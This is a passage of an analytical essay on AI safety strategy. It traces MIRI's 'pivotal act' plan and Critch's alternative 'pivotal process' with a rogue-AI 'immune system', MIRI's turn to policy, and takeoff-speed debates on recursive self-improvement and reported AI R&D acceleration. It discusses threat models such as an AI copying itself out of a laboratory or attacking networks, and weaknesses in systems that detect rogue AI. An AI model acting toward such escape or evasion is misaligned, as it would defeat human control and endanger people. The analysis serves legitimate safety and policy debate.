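Critch, an AI safety researcher who had once worked at MIRI, had argued against the plan earlier in 2022. He accepted that unsafe AGI could kill everyone and that somebody would eventually build it if the first group to build AGI let the others continue, but he wanted to change "the group" to "the world" in that second premise. It then no longer follows that the group must stop the others itself, because other people could do it. A company on its way to AGI will probably build several startling things first. It can show them to influential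 outsiders who had thought them impossible and have no stake in the company, and these people can help bring in regulation. The company then doesn't have to do everything itself, by force, at the last minute.

This reply assumes that AI will produce startling demonstrations before it becomes lethal. Someone who expects AI to go from unimpressive to overwhelming in a few months has no reason to accept that. But events since 2022 have largely supported Critch on this point. When MIRI announced its turn to policy in January 2024, it said that politicians and the public had shown more interest in extinction risk after ChatGPT and GPT-4 than it had expected. The US Senate majority leader opened a forum by asking the guests for their probability of doom. So demonstrations do persuade outsiders to listen, but they have not yet persuaded governments to stop anyone, and the argument for a pivotal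 act depends only on governments failing to do so.

Critch's other objection, which would hold even if the argument were valid, is that the plan would make a race more likely long before there was any AGI to carry it out. A company that intends to stop its rivals by force will need employees who are willing to take part, and such people are alarming to employ. Its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might leave with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company for what he saw as the greater good. Rivals would learn of the plan when staff changed jobs, fear for their own property and safety, and try harder to build AGI first. After years of waiting, the company's own team would also feel pressure to act before anyone could stop them.

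One reader replied that the company's intentions hardly matter, because once it has a safe AGI, it can ask the AGI whether to act alone or with others, and rivals can foresee that it will. I doubt this would reassure rivals, since they fear that the AGI is unsafe and its advice worthless.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, made a better reply. He distinguished actions that are unlikely to cause harm from actions that are unlikely to be followed by harm. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators blocked many tests for the virus. This reduced the harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing led to far more harm. Likewise, a cautious AGI project that renounced pivotal acts might do no damage itself, but a careless project might then kill everyone. Bensinger also thought it foolish to make people ashamed to discuss pivotal acts. Even if there is only a 10% chance that humanity will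 need one, it would be better to have spent years discussing which is the least dangerous than to choose one in a hurry.

Bensinger's and Critch's positions are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. Bensinger's argument supports studying pivotal acts, while Critch mainly opposed AI companies planning them. Critch even agreed that humanity should have some emergency means of shutting down runaway AI, as long as the companies building AGI didn't prepare it. The two positions still conflict in practice, because the people best able to study what an AGI could do tend to work at those companies or have readers there.

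Critch's alternative was a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each bring about part of the change. His example was an "immune system" for AI, combining much more secure computer networks with devices that would physically disable any equipment running a rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one organisation imposed this system on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed part of it under their own laws. He thought a process would be harder to coordinate but safer, since the world would change gradually and no one would have to fear a sudden move against them by a single laboratory.

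Yudkowsky responded by asking who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to a country that refused. He said he talked of burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such proposals are, and that a proposal can sound less frightening merely because it is vague. Other readers worked on the engineering and found that detection was harder than security. Making the system more sensitive would catch more rogue AIs but also disable more harmless computers. The system would need regular updates to keep up with the AIs it was looking for, but those updates would give attackers a way in. These are serious problems for the immune system, which Critch had offered only as a placeholder. But a group that built it alone would face them too, so they give no reason to prefer an act to a process.

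Bensinger estimated that, if anything saves the future, there is about a 2–5% chance that it will be a pivotal process. Another participant in the discussion gave roughly the same figure for planned pivotal acts. Moving someone from 3% to even odds takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 32, and they had no evidence that strong. The second participant expected the discussion to be unproductive because the two sides had such different assumptions about how smoothly the world changes. He also complained that the definition of a pivotal act excludes small shifts that might together be enough. Arbital excludes them on purpose, so that the term doesn't cover contributions as small as a truck driver's. As a result, a strategy of fifty modest improvements never gets compared with a single decisive act.

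### MIRI's changes of plan

MIRI's first plan didn't need a pivotal act. In 2000 its founders wanted to speed AI up because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, which would leave no unsafe superintelligence to stop. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky was already asking whether a superintelligence would be benevolent, and described the design features that would make it so. By about 2003 he had decided that his original assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to what people now call alignment.

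MIRI spent much of the next decade building a community of people who cared about the problem. It then decided to put less effort into public outreach and more into the mathematics of Friendly AI, its name for AI that is safe and benevolent (MIRI, 2013). It stopped running its courses in rational thinking and its annual conference, and kept only its research. MIRI's leaders disagreed about whether it should also build the AI. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, wrote in MIRI's *Friendly AI research as effective altruism* (2013) that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI in particular, or a functional equivalent, creating Friendly AI. Muehlhauser was less confident that MIRI should try. The two compromised on a mission statement whose first sentence gives MIRI the task of making sure that smarter-than-human intelligence does good. That sentence does not mention a small team building the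 AI, which is what Yudkowsky had in mind.

In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, one of MIRI's leaders explains that they preferred mathematics to persuasion because somebody had to start making technical progress and no one else would. He also expected to learn things about strategy that he could learn only by doing the research. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) left most outreach to institutes at Oxford, Cambridge and MIT and to the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell.

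At some point the plan shifted to a less ambitious AI. Eli Tyre, who knew many of the people involved, believes the switch was deliberate and happened around 2016, though he is not confident of the date. The original goal was a "sovereign", an AI that would act on its own authority to bring about what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. The new goal was an AI that would accept correction and do just enough science and engineering to stabilise the world, leaving the larger questions to people, or to software copies of people, who would have time to think.

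A limited AI is attractive because its designers have to get less right. A sovereign must have its values right in every respect, because it will keep acting on them indefinitely. At the other extreme, a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is perfectly safe but useless. Arbital describes the central problem of limited AI as finding a pivotal act such that an AI would be much safer to build if it did that act and not certain other things. Arbital acknowledges that this is difficult because most tasks big enough to matter seem to require general intelligence.

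In 2017, trends in funding and research made MIRI's leaders more worried that AGI might come fairly soon. *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* announced that the institute was exploring new directions alongside its older mathematical work, and MIRI's *2018 Update* described them in general terms. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, adjusting millions of numbers a little at a time to improve performance, and nobody fully understands the resulting networks. MIRI hoped to find a different foundation that people could understand and direct from the start. According to a footnote, the work might lead to everything needed for AIs that perform limited tasks, but not for a fully autonomous one. This fits Tyre's memory of the switch.

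MIRI kept the details private. It stressed that it was doing research, not outreach, because plenty of others were already doing outreach. It had high hopes for the research, and Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser, wrote in November 2018 that none of them expected it to die soon.

The project lasted just over two years. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Part of the trouble was that progress was slow. A slow line of research may be worth pursuing for fifty years, but Soares thought that alignment researchers were working to a deadline and should drop anything that could not meet it.

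In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal view calls a research push from about 2020 "absolutely the right bet", although it produced essentially nothing. The employee could be right, since good bets often lose, but outsiders cannot check because they have never seen most of the work.

For the next two years MIRI looked for another plan and did not find one. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he would settle for an AGI that performed some pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and that humanity was not on course to get even that. MIRI no longer had any means of performing a pivotal act, but in his exchange with Critch that June, Bensinger still thought that most of humanity's hope lay in someone carrying one out.

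In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI said it did this because it had become even less hopeful about finding a technical solution in time, and because its public outreach had gone better than expected. It thought its policy work was very unlikely to save the world, but more likely to do so than any other plan it knew of.

Since then MIRI has done what it told its supporters in 2018 it would not do. Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. Two months later MIRI's governance team released a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while keeping today's safe applications available. MIRI (2026) was still arguing for such an agreement in May,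 and its *Announcing* (2026) lists television appearances, six new papers on governance and an event at Yale on whether to ban superintelligence.

### Whether the plan was bad from the start

MIRI says, in effect, that it tried something hard and found it too hard. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had been arguing with Yudkowsky about strategy since 2004, thinks the old plan deserves more criticism than that. He mainly objects to the version from about 2013, in which a small team would build a sovereign. He argues that people could have seen it was a bad plan without any of the later evidence about alignment, and that it would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy.

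The team would have had to build its own answers to disputed questions about the nature of morality into an AI with power over everyone. Dai thinks it is unwise to do that with any philosophy that most philosophers reject, particularly on a deadline. The plan would also have given a few people the power to remake or destroy the world, when most of the world would not have trusted them with it. He says it predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it harder for anyone calling for a pause to be heard.

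His most interesting argument is that a small team working quickly and in secret could never be justifiably confident that no unnoticed dangers remained. If its members were rational, they would therefore never switch the AI on, which would make the project pointless. Switching it on anyway would be reckless.

One commenter argued that the team could avoid this dilemma by working on the problem and building only if it found a solution. Dai replied that in cryptography, some systems with published security proofs turn out years later to be insecure because a proof assumed something false about what an attacker can do. This happens even though the whole field has strong incentives to find mistakes in the proofs. Dai's argument is the stronger one, because a plan to build only if the problem is solved gives little protection when the team cannot tell a real solution from an apparent one.

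Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who described his comment as three-quarters honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocacy, objected to the form of Dai's case. As he understood it, MIRI's supporters had always said that this was a very bad plan but that every other plan was worse. He argued that because they had already conceded the plan's defects, critics could refute them only by naming a better one. A large international project, in his view, would also have to choose a philosophy, overlook hidden dangers, and leave somebody in a position to seize power.

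As an alternative, Dai had suggested delaying AI while using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more geniuses, who could then work on the problem. Byrnes answered that most of today's geniuses do not work on making AI safe, and that they have probably done more to advance unsafe AI. He argued that having more of them would speed up everything, so humanity would end up in the same place sooner. This is a good objection to producing more geniuses, but it does not address the delay itself. Byrnes thought delay could only postpone the inevitable, while Dai thinks people should have been trying to pause or slow AI all along.

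The evidence that the plan started a race is weaker than Dai suggests. He points out that Shane Legg first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and that Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. But as Byrnes observes, Yudkowsky could have given talks and made introductions without planning to build anything, or planned to build an AI without telling anyone. DeepMind's founders probably did not regard MIRI as a competitor, and they took a very different technical approach. Publicity about how powerful AI could be may instead have helped to start the race. Dai himself urged the institute in 2004 to put more resources into publicising the dangers.

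Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputes that there was such a plan, at least in the decade he has known MIRI's researchers. He remembers them trying to solve alignment, build a research field and improve the judgement of important decision-makers, and says Yudkowsky always gave substantial weight to the possibility that Dai was right. Habryka admits he knows less about the private years, and rereading the old debates made him more willing to believe that some people had wanted to build the AI. Dai's explanation is that people at MIRI had different intentions, and that Yudkowsky was both the most eager to build and the most influential. That fits the compromise of 2013 well. MIRI did also hedge, though partly by leaving other approaches to other organisations while it spent its own money on the research.

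Habryka also argued that an international ban on superintelligence would itself be a pivotal act, so MIRI never stopped working on one. If he is right, this may not count as a reversal at all. The definition partly supports him, since Arbital lists a world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies as a borderline case. A treaty that delays superintelligence for twenty years but leaves it as dangerous as before has changed little. It becomes pivotal if people use that time to make superintelligence safe to build. Yudkowsky and Soares want to use it to make human beings more intelligent so that they can solve alignment.

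A treaty among governments, with each enforcing its part, is very close to what Critch meant by a pivotal process. MIRI still believes that somebody must stop everyone from building unsafe superintelligence, but it no longer believes that an AI developer should use an AI to do it.

### How MIRI's changes answer the five questions

The plans were hard to test. The founding goal and the 2001 design are recorded in dated documents, but the plan for a limited AI and a pivotal act has to be pieced together from Arbital, a footnote and people's conflicting memories. Dai remarks that one now has to search for documentation of what everyone on LessWrong knew twelve years ago. Soares's remark that nobody expected the new research to die soon is the most testable statement in the record, and it was wrong.

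Around 2003, an argument changed Yudkowsky's mind. He thought properly about alignment for the first time and saw that intelligence does not guarantee goodness, a conclusion others can follow without knowing anything about him. In 2020, people changed their minds because of the results of MIRI's own research, which count as evidence even though only insiders saw them. Those results support giving up that line of work, but they are much weaker evidence that alignment is too hard for anyone, since Soares could not rule out that his team had simply done the research badly.

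MIRI's turn to policy in 2023 owed more to changed circumstances. Both before and after the turn, MIRI believed that superintelligence would probably kill everyone and that someone had to prevent this. But its technical options had become worse, and governments seemed more willing to listen. Bensinger could have kept his 2–5% estimate for processes and still supported the new strategy, if his estimate for a pivotal act had fallen below that.

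MIRI could have learned much of this sooner. People already knew in 2000 that intelligent beings can be wicked. By 2004, Dai had raised his objections to a small team building an AI, and most of them require no knowledge of machine learning. MIRI did not change its strategy in response to his objections or to Critch's, and the reasons it eventually gave for changing were mostly about other things. It is less clear whether MIRI could have learned earlier that the public would listen. It had chosen not to try very hard to reach the public, but before ChatGPT it also had much less to show people.

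The people who changed strategy were largely those who had held the old view, so the shift reflects changed minds, not only new staff. Yudkowsky helped found the institute that wanted to speed AI up, and he is now among the best-known people who want to stop it. Self-interest explains little of the admission in 2020. MIRI was well funded that year, with roughly $6.4 million in listed support, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy. Soares could have kept reporting steady progress on research that nobody outside could inspect, but he reported failure, and several employees left. The turn to policy rewarded its proponents with a large audience, but it also brought financial risk. At the end of 2024, MIRI had two years of reserves and was unsure who would fund it after that.

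Fashion is harder to rule out for 2023, when many people began to speak publicly about extinction within a few months of one another. MIRI said that the changed mood was one of its reasons. That is a sensible reason to lobby governments at a particular time. It would be a poor reason to believe that AI is dangerous, but MIRI had already believed that for twenty years.

MIRI's new position makes predictions that people can check before any catastrophe. It implies that alignment research will not produce a method that works for superintelligence in time, and that politicians who hear the case for a halt will increasingly support one. In a poll in the autumn of 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI, or about 2032. If AGI is still distant by then, or if governments have heard the argument for a decade and signed no agreement to halt, MIRI will have reason to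 change its plan again.

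## Whether AI progress would be sudden

The plan for a pivotal act made most sense if AI would overtake human researchers within days or weeks. Yudkowsky argued for a takeoff of that kind in 2008, and Bostrom thought in 2014 that an explosive one was likely. By 2023 many people in AI safety instead expected years of visible, fairly smooth progress. Since 2025 some have moved partway back. Both changes are easy to exaggerate, because "fast takeoff" stood for at least three different claims, and people who gave up one often kept another.

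### Three claims under one name

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long AI takes to get from roughly human level to far beyond it. According to AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI might develop, he called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. People also used "fast takeoff" to mean that progress would break with its trend, making extrapolations from earlier systems badly wrong, or that the world would get little warning, because AI would do nothing very startling until it was overwhelming.

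One of these claims can be true when another is false, as in an epidemic. If cases double every three days, a thousand cases become a million in a month. The rise is fast but follows a steady trend, so an epidemiologist who tracks cases has plenty of warning, while a minister who waits until the hospitals are full has almost none.

The claims also affect different parts of a strategy. If the transition is short, researchers have little time to repair an alignment method that fails on stronger systems. If the trend breaks, safety tests on earlier models are a poor guide to later ones. If there is little warning, governments won't act in time, and startling demonstrations won't lead to regulation as Critch hoped.

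### Christiano's test

Christiano, who then worked at OpenAI, proposed a measurable definition in *Arguments about fast takeoff* in February 2018. He called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, so even in a slow takeoff the world economy would grow about six times as fast as it does now, and faster than it ever has.

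He reasoned that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build AI that is merely very powerful. The weaker AI might raise economic growth to 50% a year rather than 100%, and he expected it to arrive years before the stronger one. He thought the real disagreement was about this earlier period. People who expect a slow takeoff think weaker AI will already have transformed the world by the time superintelligence arrives, so they expect large effects sooner than people who expect a fast takeoff.

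AI Impacts applied the same test to the past, looking for times when world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. The possible cases are all thousands of years ago, including the period between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, for which estimates of world output are little better than guesses. Even the industrial revolution was a slow takeoff by this standard.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows a weakness in the test by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. Suppose AI accounts for 0.1% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3%. World output then rises by 4% in the first year, 12% in the second and 80% in the third, and in the fourth it multiplies by more than five. Under the test, a takeoff is slow only if a four-year doubling is complete before the first one-year doubling begins.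 Here the four-year doubling is complete only late in the third year, after the first one-year doubling has begun, so the takeoff counts as fast even though AI has grown at the same rate throughout.

Tenfold growth is plausible for a single company over a short period. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put Anthropic's revenue growth at about that rate and OpenAI's at three- to fourfold. He found that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of that acceleration is only arithmetic, because the combined growth rate moves closer to Anthropic's as Anthropic's share of the total rises.

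### How AI could speed up its own improvement

The statistician I. J. Good gave the basic argument for sudden AI progress in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than any human at all intellectual tasks would also be better at designing machines, and could design one even better than itself. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

His argument shows that AI could keep improving itself, but not that each improvement would come faster than the last. If every step is much harder than the one before, a cleverer researcher may only just maintain the same pace. Whether progress speeds up depends on a number that economists and forecasters call *r*.

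Let "software" mean how much AI ability developers get from a given set of chips. Suppose that whenever the total amount of research ever done on software doubles, software doubles *r* times. Now let AI do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling software also doubles the speed of research. The time each doubling takes follows in three steps:

1. To double software once, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous one.
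2. Research now goes twice as fast as it did during the previous doubling.
3. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

If *r* is above 1, this factor is below 1 and the doublings get shorter. If *r* is below 1, they get longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

| *r* | Each doubling takes | The tenth doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
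|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long as the last | About six weeks | 4.4 years |
| 1 | As long as the last | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 14 years | 53 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. With *r* at 1.5, the equation gives infinitely many doublings in under five years, which is impossible. In practice *r* must fall as researchers use up the available improvements, so a software-only intelligence explosion would be a burst that ends when *r* drops below 1. The starting value of *r* does not determine how much AI would improve during the burst.

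The main objection is that AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and the number of chips does not double when the software does. Suppose labour and computing power matter equally, so that doubling both doubles the speed of research but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 1.41. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling of software requires 1.59 times as much research as the last. Since the research goes only 1.41 times as fast, each doubling takes 1.12 times as long as the last, and progress slows. On this assumption, *r* would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

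People who expect an explosion reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power to train, the same chips can train twice as many such models. AI researchers might also learn more from small experiments and stop hopeless ones earlier. If the number of useful experiments doubles along with software efficiency, the factor returns to 0.79. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether small experiments are a good guide to what works in the largest models. If an idea has to be tested in the largest models, better software doesn't help much, because developers keep making those models larger.

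OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It reports what researchers said they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, to a separate question, 40% of its staff. So they valued a given share of their chips somewhat more than the same share of their colleagues, but thought the agents could make up for losing some chips. These trades are small, though, and an explosion would require AI labour to grow a thousandfold while chips stayed the same.

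Work that AI cannot do might also limit the speed of AI progress. If AI did nine-tenths of a project instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old speed, the project would go only ten times as fast. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that hard-to-automate tasks could constrain progress as they take up more of researchers' time, and that computing power could matter more as other obstacles disappear.

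### The retreat from a sudden takeoff

In the 2008 debate on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to surpass humanity in weeks or hours rather than years or decades. His favourite evidence was human evolution. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and have much the same design, yet humans have been to the moon. He took this to show that a modest change in design had produced an enormous change in ability, and he thought the same could happen again.

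Hanson is an odd founder for the "slow takeoff" side, because he expected rapid change. The world economy had doubled about every thousand years under farming and about every fifteen years under industry, and he thought it might double in weeks after the next such transition. But he expected this growth to occur across a whole economy, as many people and firms traded thousands of small improvements. He denied that one system would find a few deep insights and leave everyone else behind.

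Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave the argument a more general form in 2014. He wrote that an AI's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the "optimization power" people and machines apply to improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve further. Once the AI supplies most of the optimization power itself, that power rises with its intelligence, and growth speeds up unless recalcitrance rises as quickly. The formula contains the same idea as *r* but gives no way to measure it. Bostrom had reasons to think recalcitrance might be low, but he had no data to support them.

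In a 2018 essay, Christiano disputed the evidence from evolution. Natural selection did not favor chimpanzees for being good at technology, so their failure to invent any is little evidence of how ability grows when somebody is trying to increase it. AI developers try to make every system useful because they want to sell it, so they will probably build a slightly worse version of any powerful system first. This is an argument against a broken trend and against little warning, but it hardly addresses whether the passage could be short. When Christiano published the essay, he noted that many people in AI safety strongly disagreed with him.

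Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the progress of other technologies. They took a measure such as the height of the tallest structure, extended its past progress along a straight line or an exponential curve, and worked out how many years of progress at the old rate each new record represented. They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. Grace called a jump "robust" if she judged that it clearly departed from any plausible extrapolation.

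*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported on 37 trends. Ten events caused large, robust jumps and five caused moderate, robust ones. Another 48 caused nominal jumps, but in trends so irregular that the jumps were not clearly remarkable. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* later counted 38 trends, of which 20 had at least one jump of ten years' progress or more and 15 had at least one of a hundred years or more.

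AI Impacts (2015) treats these results as a loose upper bound on how often jumps in progress happen, because the researchers mostly chose technologies that already looked discontinuous. Grace also warned that much of the data was unreliable and that the method involved many judgements.

The individual cases are more useful than the count, and people who expect a sudden takeoff would choose nuclear weapons as their precedent. Over a thousand years, chemists improved explosives from about half the strength of TNT, by weight, to about twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Physicists had discovered a new source of energy, and governments had spent billions on it. A chain reaction also needs a minimum mass of material, so there was no weak nuclear bomb to build first.

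Aeroplanes crossed the Atlantic in 1919 about four times as fast as the quickest liners. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but their speed did not count towards the transatlantic record until one could fly the whole way. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, and Grace points out that someone watching the trends in rocket speed and range could have predicted it. AI research may have a similar threshold. Models could improve smoothly for years while people still had to check every step, and then research could speed up sharply once people no longer had to. People watching the models would have had warning of the change.

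A deeper problem is that the size of a jump depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The ship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which was a jump of about 400 years on an exponential trend. But the size of British warships, which Grace used for comparison, had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that gets steeper until it heads for infinity at a definite date. On that curve the jump was only 11 or 13 years. The feedback equation also gives a hyperbola when *r* is above 1, so an intelligence explosion would look like a break to someone extending an exponential and like a continuation of the trend to someone using the right equation. The hyperbolic growth in ship size did not continue, and it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern*.

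Neural networks were meanwhile providing new evidence. In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, showed that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as developers add computing power and data. GPT-3 and its successors could do surprising things, but each followed a weaker version, much as Christiano had expected.

Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and in a written debate with Christiano in November 2021 he objected that it was misleading to present slow takeoff as faster progress. He expected regulation and inertia to keep weak AI out of most industries, and powerful AI to arrive before economic statistics could show much. The two had trouble finding predictions that they disagreed about and could check before any AI catastrophe. One of the few they found concerned the mathematics olympiad, and the result modestly favoured Yudkowsky.

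By 2023 the gradual view had a detailed model. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy estimated how much more "effective compute", a measure combining computing power with the quality of algorithms, it would take to train an AI that could do all cognitive tasks than one that could do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he estimated that developers would close this gap in about three years and build significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, regretted having used the term "slow takeoff" for views like Davidson's. He compared the forecast to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

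### The partial return since 2025

In 2025 Davidson, by then at the research nonprofit Forethought, and his colleagues studied what would happen if AI fully automated AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed. They argued from past gains in algorithms that *r* could well be above 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated a chance of about 60% that AI would compress more than three years of ordinary progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and others published that April, described month by month how AI might automate programming early in 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of the year. Both forecasts use longer timescales than Yudkowsky's hours or weeks.

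Measurements of public models also showed faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures around 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a person would need to do them. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length had been doubling about every seven months, but doubled about every three and a half months for models released in 2024 and 2025. Annual growth therefore rose from roughly threefold to roughly tenfold.

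Sudden progress need not involve AI improving itself. Reasoning models were largely a human invention. *Over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* examines a jump that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026, and notes that Anthropic also credited this jump to human efforts, without giving details. The trend broke for much the same reason as it did with superconductors, where physicists found a surprising new material in 1986 and improved on it rapidly for two years.

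METR then worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, where it interviewed about 15 people and saw results from unreleased models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the remaining conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmarks, gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

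METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved the current acceleration by increasing its training compute more quickly. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but was very uncertain about that figure. It said the estimate might be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

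The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a much larger figure from Anthropic's staff. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. But both figures could be right. If AI made people twelve times as fast at 55% of their work and no faster at the rest, they would finish all of it about twice as fast.

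OpenAI's figures are less dramatic. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that its agents finished unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) repeats a caveat from the company's report that researchers may also have learned to hand over easier tasks. The researchers credited people with nearly all the central ideas behind OpenAI's latest models, although some who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra said they had developed ideas in conversation with an AI.

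Help from AI agents had not yet made OpenAI's models improve much faster. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's best models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of Epoch's capabilities index, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 for the whole frontier since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, whereas METR found an increase of about 90% at Anthropic. The periods and models differ, so the gap may mean little, but it suggests that Anthropic's near-doubling is a risky basis for a claim about the whole industry.

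Even a true doubling would be weak evidence about whether *r* is above 1, because research speeds up whatever the value of *r* when people who used to work alone get capable assistants. Progress jumps while AI takes over the work, then gradually slows if *r* is 0.7 or keeps accelerating if *r* is 1.5. The two cases look much the same in the early stages, and Anthropic was probably at that point in October 2026. METR saw no obstacle that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation and it was not confident.

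In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will be transformative and want better evidence on whether it can improve itself. But they argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than its abilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, where they compared AI to electricity and the internet.

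If they are right, AI could take off inside a laboratory while the economy grew at an ordinary pace, and Christiano's test would show no takeoff. This is reassuring about many dangers, such as sudden mass unemployment, but less so about loss of control, because an AI that copied itself out of a laboratory or attacked computer networks would not have to wait for institutions to adopt it. Kapoor and his co-authors answer such dangers with resilience, meaning a society with many defences besides alignment. How well this works depends largely on whether institutions that are slow to adopt AI can build those defences quickly.

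### What moved people, and which way

The retreat and the return were mostly about different claims. Christiano's arguments and the smooth progress of language models gave people reason to stop expecting AI progress to break from its trend or come without warning. They have not gone back to expecting no warning, and could hardly do so when newspapers cover how fast research is moving inside AI companies. They have gone back to expecting a short transition, which Davidson's estimate of three or four years had never ruled out. Someone who went from "fast" in 2014 to "slow" in 2020 and back to "fast" in 2026 may have changed her mind less than those words suggest.

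Yudkowsky's original forecast was dated and definite about speed, but it applied only after AI reached a certain level, so no event in the following decade could contradict it. Christiano's test is precise, but its result would come too late to be much use. The clearest forecasts are about narrower questions. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed progress up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. The estimate of 1.9, with a lower bound of 1.5, surprised both.

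That makes METR's change of view the best example of learning in this dispute. Its staff changed their expectations after seeing new evidence, and they had no obvious reason to want the new conclusion. METR also contradicted its host, Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judging it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers who revise their views because of METR have weaker grounds, since they cannot see most of what persuaded it.

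Anthropic had reasons both to exaggerate its acceleration and to play it down. It was about to sell shares, and investors like to hear that a company's progress has doubled. But its chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration, which a company that wanted only to impress investors would not have done. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and defended the redactions on grounds of commercial sensitivity and safety.

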